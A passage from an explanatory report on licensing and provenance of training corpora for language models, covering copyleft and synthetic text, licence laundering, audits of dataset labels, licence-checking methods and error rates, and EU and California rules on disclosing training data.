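The likelier reason is that programmers paste code from language models into commercial products. If the model has reproduced a function from a GPL project, the company may have to release its own code or rewrite the product. A Wikipedia sentence in a company's brochure raises a similar legal question, but the company can simply delete the sentence.

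However, GPL authors gave the public permission to copy their work, and leaving it out removes a large body of carefully maintained software. Builders could publish copyleft code separately from the default download. Users who train a model for research, or who plan to release it on compatible terms, could then choose to add the code.

It is hard to estimate how much code this would recover. Kandpal and colleagues filtered GitHub discussions by the licence of the repository and kept 10 million of 19 million repositories. The ones they dropped include copyleft projects as well as projects with no licence, which nobody may redistribute.

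### Text written by other models

Kandpal and colleagues leave out text generated by language models. Some publishers put open licences on such text, but if the model was trained on unlicensed works, it is not yet clear whether the publishers have the right to license its output.

The magazine ERCIM News argues that AI output without enough human input has no copyright protection and effectively enters the public domain, so nobody can put a Creative Commons licence on it. On this view, a corpus builder may copy the text freely, and any licence label on it is meaningless.

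Most sentences a model generates may have no copyright owner, but if it repeats a page of a novel, the novelist still owns that page. A builder who publishes millions of generated documents cannot easily tell which of them contain such passages. The company that runs the model may also forbid customers by contract to train other models on its output, and that contract binds them regardless of the text's copyright status.

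Even corpora built cautiously contain some model-generated text. The Common Pile, for example, has transcripts that OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper produced from 1.1 million YouTube videos. These transcripts are fairly safe to include because they mostly repeat words that the speakers released under CC BY.

Common Corpus is a harder case because some passages labelled as public domain may contain sentences written by a model trained on unlicensed text. Its team built OCRonos from Meta's Llama 3 to repair badly scanned text, and Langlais and colleagues acknowledge that on heavily damaged pages it can rewrite the text rather than strictly correct it.

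Builders can record which model wrote or altered a document so that users can decide whether to use it. For wholly synthetic data, Baack and colleagues recommend publishing the prompts, the models and the source of the seed data (the texts the models started from).

### Licences older than language models

Many authors chose an open licence long before anyone used their work to train a chatbot. Kandpal and colleagues concede that such a licence does not show that the author had AI training in mind, but argue that most open licences cover future technology, with wording such as "in all media and formats whether now known or hereafter devised".

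Creative Commons partly agrees with the critics. In its *Update on CC Signals* (2026), it writes that it did not design the licences with the scale and harms of profit-driven AI in mind. Some creators welcome the use of their work in AI and others object, but the licences do not reflect this difference. Creative Commons also accepts that people often read its licences as permission to train, and that this reading follows from the licences' broad permissions and limited conditions.

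The objection that contributors did not agree to AI uses of their work is weakest for redistribution. An editor who contributed to Wikipedia in 2010 may not have foreseen language models, but the licence they accepted already let strangers copy whole articles and pass them on. Publishing those articles in a corpus is close to what the editor agreed to, while training a commercial model on them is further from it, even if the licence or the law allows the training.

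Creative Commons has decided not to revise its licences for now. They cover only copyright and related rights, and deliberately leave other uses unrestricted. If a creator adds a term such as "no AI training", Creative Commons' trademark policy forbids presenting the work as CC-licensed, so reusers can trust that CC BY means the same thing everywhere. Creative Commons also doubts that one licence could satisfy all its users, since some consider any control beyond copyright a betrayal of openness and others consider it essential.

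Creative Commons is developing a separate tool called CC Signals. It first proposed a set of preferences that developers would respect voluntarily, but the community replied that preferences without enforcement change little. According to Creative Commons' *cc signals* page, participants at a meeting in Chicago in November 2026 refined the first legal tool, and an alpha version is due in early 2027. Until then, a builder who wants to respect such preferences has to record them separately from the licence.

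### Releasing records with mixed licences

The builder of a mixed corpus has to meet the conditions of each document's licence. For Creative Commons material, this means appropriate credit, a link to the licence and a note of any changes, in any reasonable manner. The ordinary fields of a record can meet most of these conditions. Here is a page from Shoreline's imaginary wiki:

```
{
  "id": "wiki-20871",
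  "text": "The island ferry links the harbour with...",
  "source": "coastal-wiki",
  "license": "CC-BY-SA-4.0",
  "license_file": "LICENSES/CC-BY-SA-4.0.txt",
  "attribution": "Contributors to Coastal Wiki, 'Island ferry', revision 20871",
  "url": "coastwiki.example/Island_ferry",
  "changes": "Removed wiki markup; replaced two email addresses"
}
```

Listing hundreds of editors would be impractical, so the record names them collectively and gives the page's address, where readers can open the edit history. Under Wikipedia's terms of use, a link of this kind counts as credit. The licence text is long, so the builder stores it in a file in the `LICENSES` folder instead of repeating it in every record. Anyone who redistributes the data must include a copy of that file.

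The `changes` field can be short, and thousands of records can share the same value. If the builder removed passages or merged pages, the field should mention it. The datasheet alone could reasonably describe steps that affected every document, but a user who receives only one shard might never see it.

Code needs one more metadata field, for copyright notices. The MIT licence requires anyone who passes on the code to include the original notice, which usually sits at the top of the file. A corpus builder who removes these notices from the text, as AI2 did for Dolma, can still comply by moving them into a separate field. The Common Pile team checked repositories with more than one licence and kept the code only if every licence was open.

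Share-alike applies to adapted versions of the document that carries the condition. If Shoreline's builder shortens the wiki page, the shortened page stays under CC BY-SA, and the papers next to it keep their own licences. If the builder combines the page with a CC BY paper into one article, the whole article must be under CC BY-SA or a compatible licence. If the paper were under a non-commercial licence instead, the builder could not publish the combination, because no licence would satisfy both sets of terms.

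CC BY-SA 4.0 can also affect European builders who hold the EU database right in their corpus. If the corpus includes most of another protected database, it counts as an adaptation, and the builder must license its own database right on share-alike terms, though not the other documents. This could matter for a corpus that includes an entire European wiki, but not for one that includes a few pages.

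### Do the conditions reach the trained model?

The Creative Commons guide gives both a legal answer and a cautious one, which assumes the strictest reading of the law. Under the cautious answer, developers credit the creators, for example with a link to the dataset. If they publicly share a model or outputs based on share-alike text, they must use the same licence. If the text is licensed only for non-commercial use, every stage from copying to release must be non-commercial. Creative Commons warns that developers who follow this guidance will probably do more than the law requires.

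Legally, the licence conditions apply only where the developer needs copyright permission. Share-alike would apply to a released model if no copyright exception covered the training or the release and the model contained protected expression from the text. Creative Commons points out that the only way to find such memorised expression at present is to look for outputs that closely resemble the original. Nobody can therefore certify that a model contains none.

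Creative Commons' current position, from April 2026, is that licence conditions often do not apply to AI training, though they sometimes might. Some countries have exceptions broad enough to make the training lawful regardless of the conditions. In earlier advice, Creative Commons told creators that a more restrictive licence is not an effective way to prevent training and may block uses they want, such as translation.

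If a copyright exception covers the training, a company can train a model on the whole of Wikipedia and keep the model closed. This weakens share-alike considerably. Szkalej and Senftleben, legal scholars at the University of Amsterdam, say many commons projects rely on share-alike to prevent others from misappropriating open knowledge.

Bommarito and colleagues argue that a licence is a contract, so a developer with a good fair use defence might still be liable for breaking its terms. They cite a survey of 279 cases, in which American courts mostly found that copyright law did not bar contract claims. But the Creative Commons licences state that users need not comply where a copyright exception, such as fair use, applies. The contract argument is therefore stronger for websites whose terms of service forbid scraping or training than for text under CC BY-SA.

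It is easier to give attribution for a dataset than for a model's answer. Creative Commons' *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026) suggests that developers who used a defined dataset cite it by name, and that others list the domains or addresses they crawled. It acknowledges that a list of millions of links means little to most readers. For a corpus like Shoreline, one citation leads readers to records that name every author.

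Crediting the sources of a single answer is much harder than crediting those of a corpus, since even a word-for-word match does not show where the model learned a fact. Bommarito and colleagues call it difficult and expensive, if not impossible. Kandpal and colleagues regard it as an open research problem, but consider attribution in a corpus relatively straightforward.

Systems that retrieve documents while answering can do better, since the source is available to them. Creative Commons describes models from Pleias, the company behind Common Corpus, that answer only from retrieved sources and include supporting quotations.

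## How are licence claims checked, and how often are they wrong?

A user can meet every condition of a licence and still infringe copyright, because the person who attached the licence may have had no right to do so. Licence laundering means redistributing a work under a licence its owner never gave. According to Biderman, people often download data, modify it and upload it again with the wrong licence. Some do this deliberately, but many do it by mistake.

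### Cases of licence laundering

YouTube lets people who upload a video choose between its standard licence, which is not open, and CC BY. Biderman found clips from the series *Breaking Bad*, whole episodes of the anime *Sailor Moon* and parodies with long scenes from an *Avengers* film, all marked CC BY. Transcribing these videos for a corpus would add the studios' dialogue to it, labelled as free for anyone to share.

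The data-sharing site Kaggle hosts a copy of the discussions on Hacker News, a technology forum run by the company Y Combinator. An account named "Y Combinator" posted the copy, and the copy's page shows both the MIT licence and CC0. When asked, the company could not confirm that the account was its own, and the forum prohibits commercial use.

A fan wiki's open licence may not cover all of its text. For the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues downloaded about 330,000 wikis that had an open licence or a public domain label and had been archived by wikiteam, a group of volunteers. Some consisted of song lyrics or transcripts. A fan who types out a song can license their own comments on it, but not the songwriter's words. The team removed the wikis that appeared to contain a lot of such material.

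The most expensive example is Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books taken from a pirate library and circulated under an MIT label. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how it reached the training data of Claude, LLaMA and BloombergGPT before a Danish rights organisation forced its withdrawal in 2023. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not, and the MIT label did not change how the copies had been obtained.

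A reviewer can quickly recognise a famous film or song, but the news aggregator's CC BY copy of the ferry article would be much harder to catch, because there is no sign in the text that the newspaper had reserved its rights.

### How often are dataset labels wrong?

Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, audited 1,858 datasets from 44 popular collections. The datasets contain examples for fine-tuning, the later stages in which a model learns to follow instructions. Legal and machine-learning experts worked through each one in four steps:

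1. Gather every statement about the dataset's licence from the collection itself, GitHub, arXiv, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, a site that linked papers to code and data.
2. Look for a licence that the dataset's authors gave to the data. A licence for the accompanying code did not count, nor did a Hugging Face label that somebody else had added.
3. Identify the type of licence, or record that there was none.
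4. Classify the licence by whether it allows commercial use, requires credit or has a share-alike condition, and use the strictest terms if there are several licences.

The auditors then compared their findings with the labels on the three platforms. The last three columns of the table show what they found when a platform's label allowed commercial use.

| Platform | Datasets with no licence listed | Datasets labelled for commercial use | Auditors agreed | Auditors found no licence for the data | Auditors found a non-commercial or academic licence |
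|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 519 | 349 (67%) | 112 | 58 |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 462 | 176 (38%) | 164 | 122 |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 351 | 313 (89%) | 31 | 7 |

The licence labels on Hugging Face were right less than four times in ten. Mahari and colleagues think the main cause of the errors is that contributors mistake the licence on a GitHub repository's code for a licence on the data. Their search reduced the share of datasets without a known licence to 31%, so many of the missing licences existed but the platforms had not recorded them.

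The paper also reports that GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code label datasets too permissively in 29%, 27% and 16% of cases. These figures count a missing label as too permissive if the real licence forbids commercial use. On Hugging Face, 217 of the 505 datasets that make up the 27% had no label at all. A cautious user would leave out an unlabelled dataset, but might use one wrongly labelled as allowing commercial use.

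The percentages are less precise than one would expect from a sample of 1,858 datasets. Five collections supply 1,711 of them, and the team deliberately kept overlapping datasets, so one mistake could be counted many times. The non-commercial category also includes datasets generated with OpenAI's models, whose terms of use forbid customers to develop competing models. Mahari and colleagues acknowledge that these terms may not bind third parties.

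The audit also could not catch every case of laundering, because it established which licence a dataset's authors had declared but generally did not check whether they owned the text. If somebody had scraped lyrics and released them under the MIT licence, the auditors could have recorded that label as correct.

### What happens to labels further along

Later studies trace licences from datasets to models and applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) covered 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 GitHub projects. In 35.5% of the cases where an application used a model, the developers dropped restrictive terms and released the application under a permissive licence.

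The 2026 study traces 232,270 chains, each consisting of a dataset, a model trained on it and an application that uses the model. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Where all three had one, permissive terms carried through to the application 95.1% of the time, but share-alike terms did so in only 739 of 15,678 cases (4.7%).

One example is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that 1,656 GitHub applications use. It is labelled Apache 2.0, but nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence and three have share-alike terms.

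Jewitt and colleagues call all of this laundering, a broader use of the word than passing off a television clip as CC BY. Licence conditions on training data often do not extend to the trained model, so a permissive label on a model may be valid even if some of its data was share-alike. The 4.7% therefore measures how rarely a label is passed on, and is weak evidence of how often anyone broke the law. The sample is also unusual, because only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data.

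In the study, a tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the steps in which a model with a definite licence was trained on unlicensed data. This suggests that checking those datasets would do the most good. Settling the licence status of just a few, such as ImageNet-1K, The Pile and BookCorpus, would clear up many chains at once.

Even a correctly labelled work can lack the documents its licence requires. The same group's *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 38,518 datasets, models and applications labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD. More than 96% of the datasets and models lacked the required full licence text or notices. The researchers searched for likely file names instead of downloading whole repositories, so they will have missed some documents, but probably not enough to change the result much.

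### Why programs misread licences

Corpus builders cannot read billions of web pages, so they usually check licences with a program first. According to Baack and colleagues, the Common Pile's web search covered only Creative Commons licences because pages under these licences usually contain a standard identifier in their HTML, whereas people describe other open licences in too many different ways. Even a search for Creative Commons licences can miss pages that are under one and flag pages that are not.

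| What the page contains | What a simple search concludes | What is actually true |
|---|---|---|
| A Creative Commons badge, as an image | No licence, if the program reads only the visible text | The page may be open |
| A footer stating that the site's icons are under CC BY | The page is CC BY | Only the icons are |
| A blog with many photographs, each under a different licence | The page has one of these licences | The text may have none |
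| An article that discusses CC BY and links to it | The page is CC BY | The link is part of the discussion |
| "Licensed under MIT-ish terms" | MIT, or no licence | Nobody can tell without asking |
| "All rights reserved / CC-BY" | CC BY | The owner has contradicted themselves |

The owner can also give conflicting signals, for instance when the terms of service forbid what robots.txt allows. EleutherAI found that most public domain works have no machine-readable mark to detect, and that their status often appears only in a website's small print.

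*GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper et al., 2026) describes C5, a collection of 148 million pages from seven Common Crawl crawls. C5's software improves on simple text searches by parsing the HTML. It records whether each licence appeared in the page's head, body or footer, whether it was a metadata tag or an ordinary link, and whether several licences conflict. A tag in the head counts as stronger evidence than a link in the middle of an article.

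Van Oort and colleagues wanted no false positives in their Dutch corpus. They grouped the pages by domain and removed any without CC0, public domain or CC BY terms. They then kept only pages with the licence in the header or footer, since notices there usually cover the whole site. The sentence about icons would pass this second filter because it is in the footer, so somebody still has to read the notices. One person can do this for a domain, which may have thousands of pages.

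Anyone checking a scientific paper's licence can compare several catalogues. *Lit2Vec* (2026), a chemistry corpus, accepts a paper's licence only if at least two of Crossref, Unpaywall and OpenAlex agree and none conflicts. All three agreed for 62.6% of the accepted papers. The match came from only Crossref and Unpaywall for 24.6%, Unpaywall and OpenAlex for 12.2%, and Crossref and OpenAlex for 0.6%.

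These rates measure agreement, and the catalogues could agree on a wrong licence. The nonprofit OurResearch built both Unpaywall and OpenAlex, so a match between those two is weaker evidence than a match with Crossref, where publishers register their articles. The rule also accepts any licence the catalogues agree on, so anyone building an open corpus would have to remove the roughly 62,000 papers under CC BY-NC.

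Licence-detection programs work best on code, because developers usually put a standard licence text in its own file. EleutherAI considers code the one area where detection tools are reliable enough. These tools can recognise the MIT licence, but they cannot tell whether the uploader wrote the files.

### Can AI models do the checking?

Biderman's team found that language models struggled with licence icons when used as reviewers. Many AI agents also could not see the sidebars and footers where licences usually appear. When people and AI tools reviewed the same web material and disagreed, another person settled the disagreement, usually in favour of the human reviewer.

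LG AI Research, a Korean company laboratory, is more optimistic. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, argue that a dataset's legal risk depends on every earlier redistribution as well as on its current licence. They think tracing all of these is too much work for lawyers and propose using AI agents instead. LG AI Research's *About NEXUS*, the help page for the resulting database, says the company's system is generally more precise than human reviewers. Even so, licensed lawyers check every finding, and the company does not guarantee accuracy.

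The two assessments concern different tasks. Programs have an advantage in tracing a dataset, which means finding and reading many documents, while judging a web page's licence often depends on layout and images. The Common Pile collected its data in late 2024, and newer models may be better at reading licence badges. A builder can measure any model's accuracy by having people check a random sample of its decisions.

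### How the Common Pile team checked its sources

Biderman describes three acceptable origins for a licence claim. It can come from the original author, from an institution with a very good record (the team trusts only the Library of Congress and HathiTrust, a partnership of libraries), or from a law that settles the status of government documents. For web pages, the team proceeded as follows:

1. Take 52 Common Crawl snapshots, about half of those available, from every year up to 2024.
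2. Search the HTML for CC BY, CC BY-SA or CC0 markers, with a pattern adapted from C4Corpus, an earlier project of the same kind.
3. Rank the domains by how much text they contribute, and review the 1,000 largest by hand.
4. Keep a domain only if the licence clearly covers all its text, and not just images or some of the articles.
5. Extract the main text, and remove duplicates and low-quality pages.

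Of the 1,000 domains, 537 passed, so nearly half of the largest sites found by the pattern search were unsuitable. This is one of the few direct measurements of how well such a search works. The rate could be different among smaller sites, which the team did not review and therefore left out. That will have excluded most personal blogs with a genuine CC BY notice.

For other sources, the evidence and the extra checks vary.

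| Source | Where the licence claim comes from | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | The uploader's choice of CC BY | Over 2,000 channels picked by hand |
| Wikis outside Wikimedia | The label on the archived copy | Wikis with many lyrics or transcripts removed |
| Code | Licences detected in the repository | Every licence found must be open |
| Open-access books | The Directory of Open Access Books | The book's opening or closing pages must contain an approved licence statement |
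| Fine-tuning datasets | The Data Provenance Initiative's audit | Text from recognised public domain sources, none of it model-generated |
| 6.3 million scientific papers | The Semantic Scholar catalogue | Only CC BY, CC BY-SA, CC0 and public domain papers kept |

For YouTube, the team reversed the usual order by choosing trustworthy publishers first and then looking for CC BY videos. The channels belong to professional, government and academic organisations that publish their own material and have a financial interest in getting the licence right. Reviewers confirmed that the channels were official, in part by checking email domains. They then spot-checked the videos and removed the whole channel if they found a single problem. This process yielded more than 470,000 hours of speech.

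The team also changed what it asked reviewers, from whether they could use a source to whether they could find a reason to disqualify it. Biderman says this left less usable data but made the results far more reliable. A reviewer looking for reasons to reject a wiki is more likely to check what its users have posted instead of stopping at the CC BY-SA footer.

Kandpal and colleagues left out three sources that failed the licence check altogether: OpenAlex, the Kaggle copy of Hacker News and YouTube Commons. YouTube Commons contains transcripts from two million videos labelled CC BY, many of them falsely.

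The licence claims for scientific papers are probably the least reliable. Their metadata comes from Semantic Scholar, which is a catalogue like OpenAlex rather than an author or one of the two trusted libraries, so any error in it would pass straight into the corpus. Checking a random sample by hand would show whether its licences are more accurate than OpenAlex's. Even perfect metadata would leave some errors, because a public domain government report can quote a long passage from a book that is still in copyright.

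### How Common Corpus establishes that copyright has expired

More than half of Common Corpus is in the public domain, much of it old books and newspapers, so its builders mostly have to check dates and authors. Where Langlais and colleagues could not rely on a library's own assurance, they applied these rules:

- For authors from outside the United States, copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. The team looked up dates of death in library records and in Wikidata, an open database of facts.
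- For newspapers and works whose author they could not identify, they accepted publications from before 1884. This allows for an author who lived another 70 years after publication, followed by the 70 years of protection.
- For American authors, copyright lasts for 95 years from publication.
- Scanning an old work creates no new rights. Article 14 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive supports this rule.

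The appendix that lists the rules says "after 1884", but this must be a mistake. The descriptions of the Spanish and Dutch collections say the team kept titles from before 1884, which is the only reading that makes sense.

The 1884 rule is cautious, since it could fail only for a work whose author lived more than 70 years after publishing it. The rule for named authors depends on finding the right person. If a program matches a novelist who died in 1970 to a namesake who died in 1890, it will release the novel too early.

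Common Corpus's rules can also give a different answer from the Common Pile's, which follow American law. If a British author published a novel in the United States in 1925 and died in 1960, the Common Pile can accept the book because it appeared before 1929. Common Corpus has to wait until 2031 under its rule for non-American authors.

Several of the newspaper collections that Langlais and colleagues describe extend well into the twentieth century, including the American one, which runs to 1963, and the European one, which runs to 1990. None of the date rules would put a 1990 article in the public domain, so users depend on the library's own clearance for any text that recent.

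The evidence for Common Corpus's licence claims is weaker for modern science. It uses papers that OpenAlex lists as CC BY, CC BY-SA or public domain, which provide 192 billion tokens, or 68% of its science collection. Kandpal and colleagues criticise this approach because OpenAlex's licence data is known to be inaccurate. Common Corpus also includes YouTube Commons, where the main evidence for a video's licence is the uploader's label.

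The Common Pile team also objects that Common Corpus lacks full licence information for some documents. The later version of the Common Corpus paper claims a licence for every document in one place and only for "the vast majority" of the corpus in another. Even where a record has a licence value, no field gives the reason for it, so a reader who sees "Public Domain" cannot tell whether the builder relied on a date of death, the 1884 rule or a library's statement.

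### Traceable licences

Danish Dynaword's answer to this problem is the traceable licence. Enevoldsen and colleagues want the documentation to state the fact that makes a text free, such as the year in which the author died, so that anybody can check the conclusion. For a 1925 novel, a traceable record might contain these fields (the author is invented):

```
{
  "license": "LicenseRef-PublicDomain-EU",
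  "license_basis": "author's life plus 70 years",
  "author": "Edith Marlow",
  "author_died": 1951,
  "evidence": "national library authority file, entry 40718",
  "free_from": "2022-01-01"
}
```

If the library later corrects the year to 1961, a program can recalculate the last line and find that the book is protected until the end of 2031. If the record had only a "Public Domain" label, somebody would have to research the book again. For openly licensed works, the equivalent facts are who granted the licence, where they stated it and whether they owned the work.

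During review, Dynaword's maintainers reject a dataset if the person redistributing it lacks permission to license it. For licensing reasons, they left out several parts of Danish Gigaword, the older collection they started from, including 32 million tokens from Twitter and 100 million from Common Crawl. They also dropped a small set of copyrighted film and television subtitles from OpenSubtitles that Gigaword's first release had included.

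This standard is practical for a corpus with a few dozen sources, most of which have a single owner. Nobody could research 6.3 million papers by hand, but a program could save each PDF's licence line and its location. The evidence would be less thorough than a lawyer's review, but users could still check it.

### How many errors are acceptable?

Suppose a team building a corpus checks 1,000 papers and finds that seven have the wrong licence. Biderman asks whether the team should use the other 993, and whether the answer would change if it found 70.

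The seven papers are easy to remove, but the unchecked papers probably contain errors at a similar rate, and nobody knows which papers have them. If the 1,000 papers were a random sample, the 95% interval for the true error rate is roughly 0.3% to 1.4%. At either end of that range, a count at least as extreme as seven would occur in only about 3% of samples.

The table applies three possible results to a subset the size of the Common Pile's 6.3 million scientific papers. The counts are hypothetical because Biderman's seven errors are not a measurement of that subset.

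| Wrong labels in a random sample of 1,000 | 95% interval for the error rate | Wrongly labelled papers among 6.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0.4% | Up to about 25,000 |
| 7 | 0.3% to 1.4% | About 19,000 to 88,000 |
| 70 | 5.5% to 8.8% | About 350,000 to 550,000 |

Finding no errors in a sample does not rule out thousands in the full corpus. To show that fewer than one paper in 10,000 is mislabelled, a team would have to check about 30,000 papers without finding an error. Reviewers also miss some errors. If they catch only two thirds of the wrong labels and find seven, the sample contains about ten or eleven.

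A team that finds seven errors should first look for a common cause. Suppose five of them come from one publisher, which supplies 100,000 of the 6.3 million papers. The sample would include about 16 of that publisher's papers, so nearly a third of those would have errors. Excluding the publisher would remove 1.6% of the papers and reduce the observed error rate to two in 984, or 0.2%. The team should then draw a new sample to confirm the improvement, because it used the old sample to choose which publisher to exclude.

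If the errors have no common cause, a second check can remove many of them. The team could require a licence statement in the paper itself, as the Common Pile does for open-access books. If about 44,000 papers have wrong licence claims and 5% of these happen to contain an approved statement anyway, 2,200 errors would remain. The check would also discard correctly licensed papers, possibly many, whose statements the program could not read.

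The harm from a wrong label also depends on the document. Many wrong labels in a science corpus will be on papers that anyone can already read online, perhaps under CC BY-NC instead of CC BY. Redistributing one of these papers is still an infringement, but it does less damage than giving away a current novel. A 0.7% error rate might be tolerable for the papers but unacceptable for a collection of recent books.

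Discarding all 6.3 million papers because of 44,000 errors would also remove more than six million whose authors did give permission. At an error rate near 0.7%, it is reasonable to use the collection, provided the builder publishes the sample result, keeps the evidence in each record and removes papers when owners complain. At 7%, about one paper in 14 would have a wrong licence claim, and the builder should hold back the collection until a better check has lowered the rate.

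There is no agreed limit on how many licence claims can be wrong. Biderman says that each organisation has to decide with its lawyers, and would like the community to set standards for acceptable error rates and how to verify them. Those standards would have to specify how builders choose the sample they check. They would also have to define an error, because Mahari and colleagues' figures for Hugging Face change greatly depending on whether a missing licence counts as a wrong one.

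## What must developers disclose, and how are refusals recorded?

Corpus builders still decide how many licence errors to accept, but the law now sets a minimum for what developers must tell the public about their training data. The most detailed rule, Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act, applies to every developer that offers a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform many different tasks) in the EU, even if the model is free and open-source.

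### The EU template

Developers must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training, on a form from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act for these models. The form is in the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (24 July 2025). The summary covers data used at every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning, whether or not copyright protects it. It excludes documents that a model only looks up while answering.

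The summary rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the EU market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and may leave gaps in the summary if they justify them. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, but enforcement of the summary rule began on schedule, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

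| Part of the template | What the developer must publish | Thresholds and limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General information | Developer, model, release date, types of content, languages, latest collection date | Size as one of three ranges; for text, under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more |
| 2.1 Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset; a general description of the others | "Large" means over 3% of all the public data of that kind, such as text |
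| 2.2 Private datasets | Whether rights holders licensed data commercially, and of what kind; names or a description of other private datasets | Names only if they are already publicly known |
| 2.3 Crawled data | Names and behaviour of crawlers, months of collection, kinds of site, most relevant domains | Top 10% of domains by amount of content; for small and medium-sized companies, 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower |
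| 2.4 User data | Whether the developer trained on users' data, and from which services | General description |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | Models that generated the data | Names of models on the market; a description of others |
| 2.6 Other sources | For example, books the developer scanned itself | General description |
| 3. Processing | How the developer respects opt-outs and removes illegal content | General description |

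The 3% threshold can leave large sources unnamed. Suppose a developer trained on the seven sources in Dolma as separate public datasets. Together they contain about 3,060 billion tokens, so the threshold would be about 92 billion. The developer would have to name Common Crawl, C4 and the code collection, but not the Reddit posts, which fall just below the threshold at 89 billion tokens, or the scientific papers, Wikipedia and the books.

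Books3, the pirated collection of 196,640 books, would contain about 21 billion tokens if its books were as long as Project Gutenberg's. Any developer with more than about 700 billion tokens of public text could therefore use it without naming it. The developer could mention in the general description of smaller datasets that some contain copyrighted works, but an author would not learn which ones.

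The domain list covers only sites that the developer crawled itself or had crawled on its behalf. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a developer that took all its web text from there would not have to list any sites. A company that crawled a million domains itself would list 100,000, and a small company that did the same would list 1,000. Domains are ranked by amount of content, so a local newspaper might appear on neither list. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of this rule soon after the Commission published the template.

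In a January draft, the Commission's AI Office (2025) proposed that developers disclose the overall size of their licensed data and list the main private datasets from other third parties, meaning any above 5% of that category. It also proposed a separate list of domains for each kind of data. The final form doesn't require the size of licensed data, and it allows one list of domains to cover all kinds of data, including text and images.

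The Commission recommends that developers voluntarily tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular site whose domain is not on the list. The AI Office checks whether a developer has filled in the form properly, but not whether any particular work was in the training data.

### What developers have published

For months, very few developers complied. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found four summaries in a January 2026 search, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI. The search also found a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, but nothing from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

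The team rated each document as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient on 242 points, and gave more weight to the important ones. It then averaged the ratings into a transparency score, for whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness score, for whether people can find and understand it. The Swiss summary for the Apertus models received 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, while Microsoft's summary for Phi-4 received 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered the form's question about whether it trained on public data by writing that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

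A high score means that the developer filled in the form well, but the form may still tell the public little. Bria scored 87% and 95% with a short summary because it uses only licensed data, about which the template requires very little. The scores also depend on one researcher's judgement. A second researcher checked the scoring and recorded no disagreements, but did not score the documents independently.

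The approach of enforcement produced many more summaries. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before the AI Office gained its powers, although OpenAI had released the model in December 2025. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from 7 August, found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Most mentioned Common Crawl without stating which crawls they had used, so outsiders could not look up the pages. By December the lab had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them. These are some of its grades:

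| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias 1.0 | Pleias | A | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), AI Accountability Lab accepts the description of the crawlers in Anthropic's summary but finds too little detail on what they copied. Common Crawl is the only dataset that Anthropic names.

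OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) fills in nearly every box. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the top range on the form. Common Crawl is again the only public dataset it names. In the box for the most relevant domains, OpenAI lists types of site, such as "legal and government resources", but no specific domains. On licensed data, it ticks an extra box marked "other" instead of "yes" or "no", with a note about "broad partnerships". It says it did not train on users' interactions with the model but did train on their interactions with its other services, and gives ChatGPT as an example.

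OpenAI gives its crawling period as about March 2013 to May 2026. The company was founded in December 2015 and announced GPTBot, the only crawler it names, in 2023. The early years must therefore refer to copies that somebody else made, or to the dates of the pages rather than of the crawl. OpenAI could have stated which if capture and collection dates had separate fields.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. These requests went to developers that had not published the form or had not answered informal questions. A company that ignores a second request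 can be fined for that alone.

### California's AB 2013 and other laws

California's law, Assembly Bill 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems that developers have made available to Californians since the start of 2022, with exceptions for security, aircraft and national defence. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets on their websites. It has to include:

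- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the data serves the system's purpose
- the number and types of data points, in general ranges if the developer prefers
- whether the data includes copyrighted, trademarked or patented material or is entirely in the public domain
- whether the developer bought or licensed it
- whether it includes personal information or aggregate information about consumers
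- how the developer cleaned or modified it
- when the data was collected, and when the developer first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

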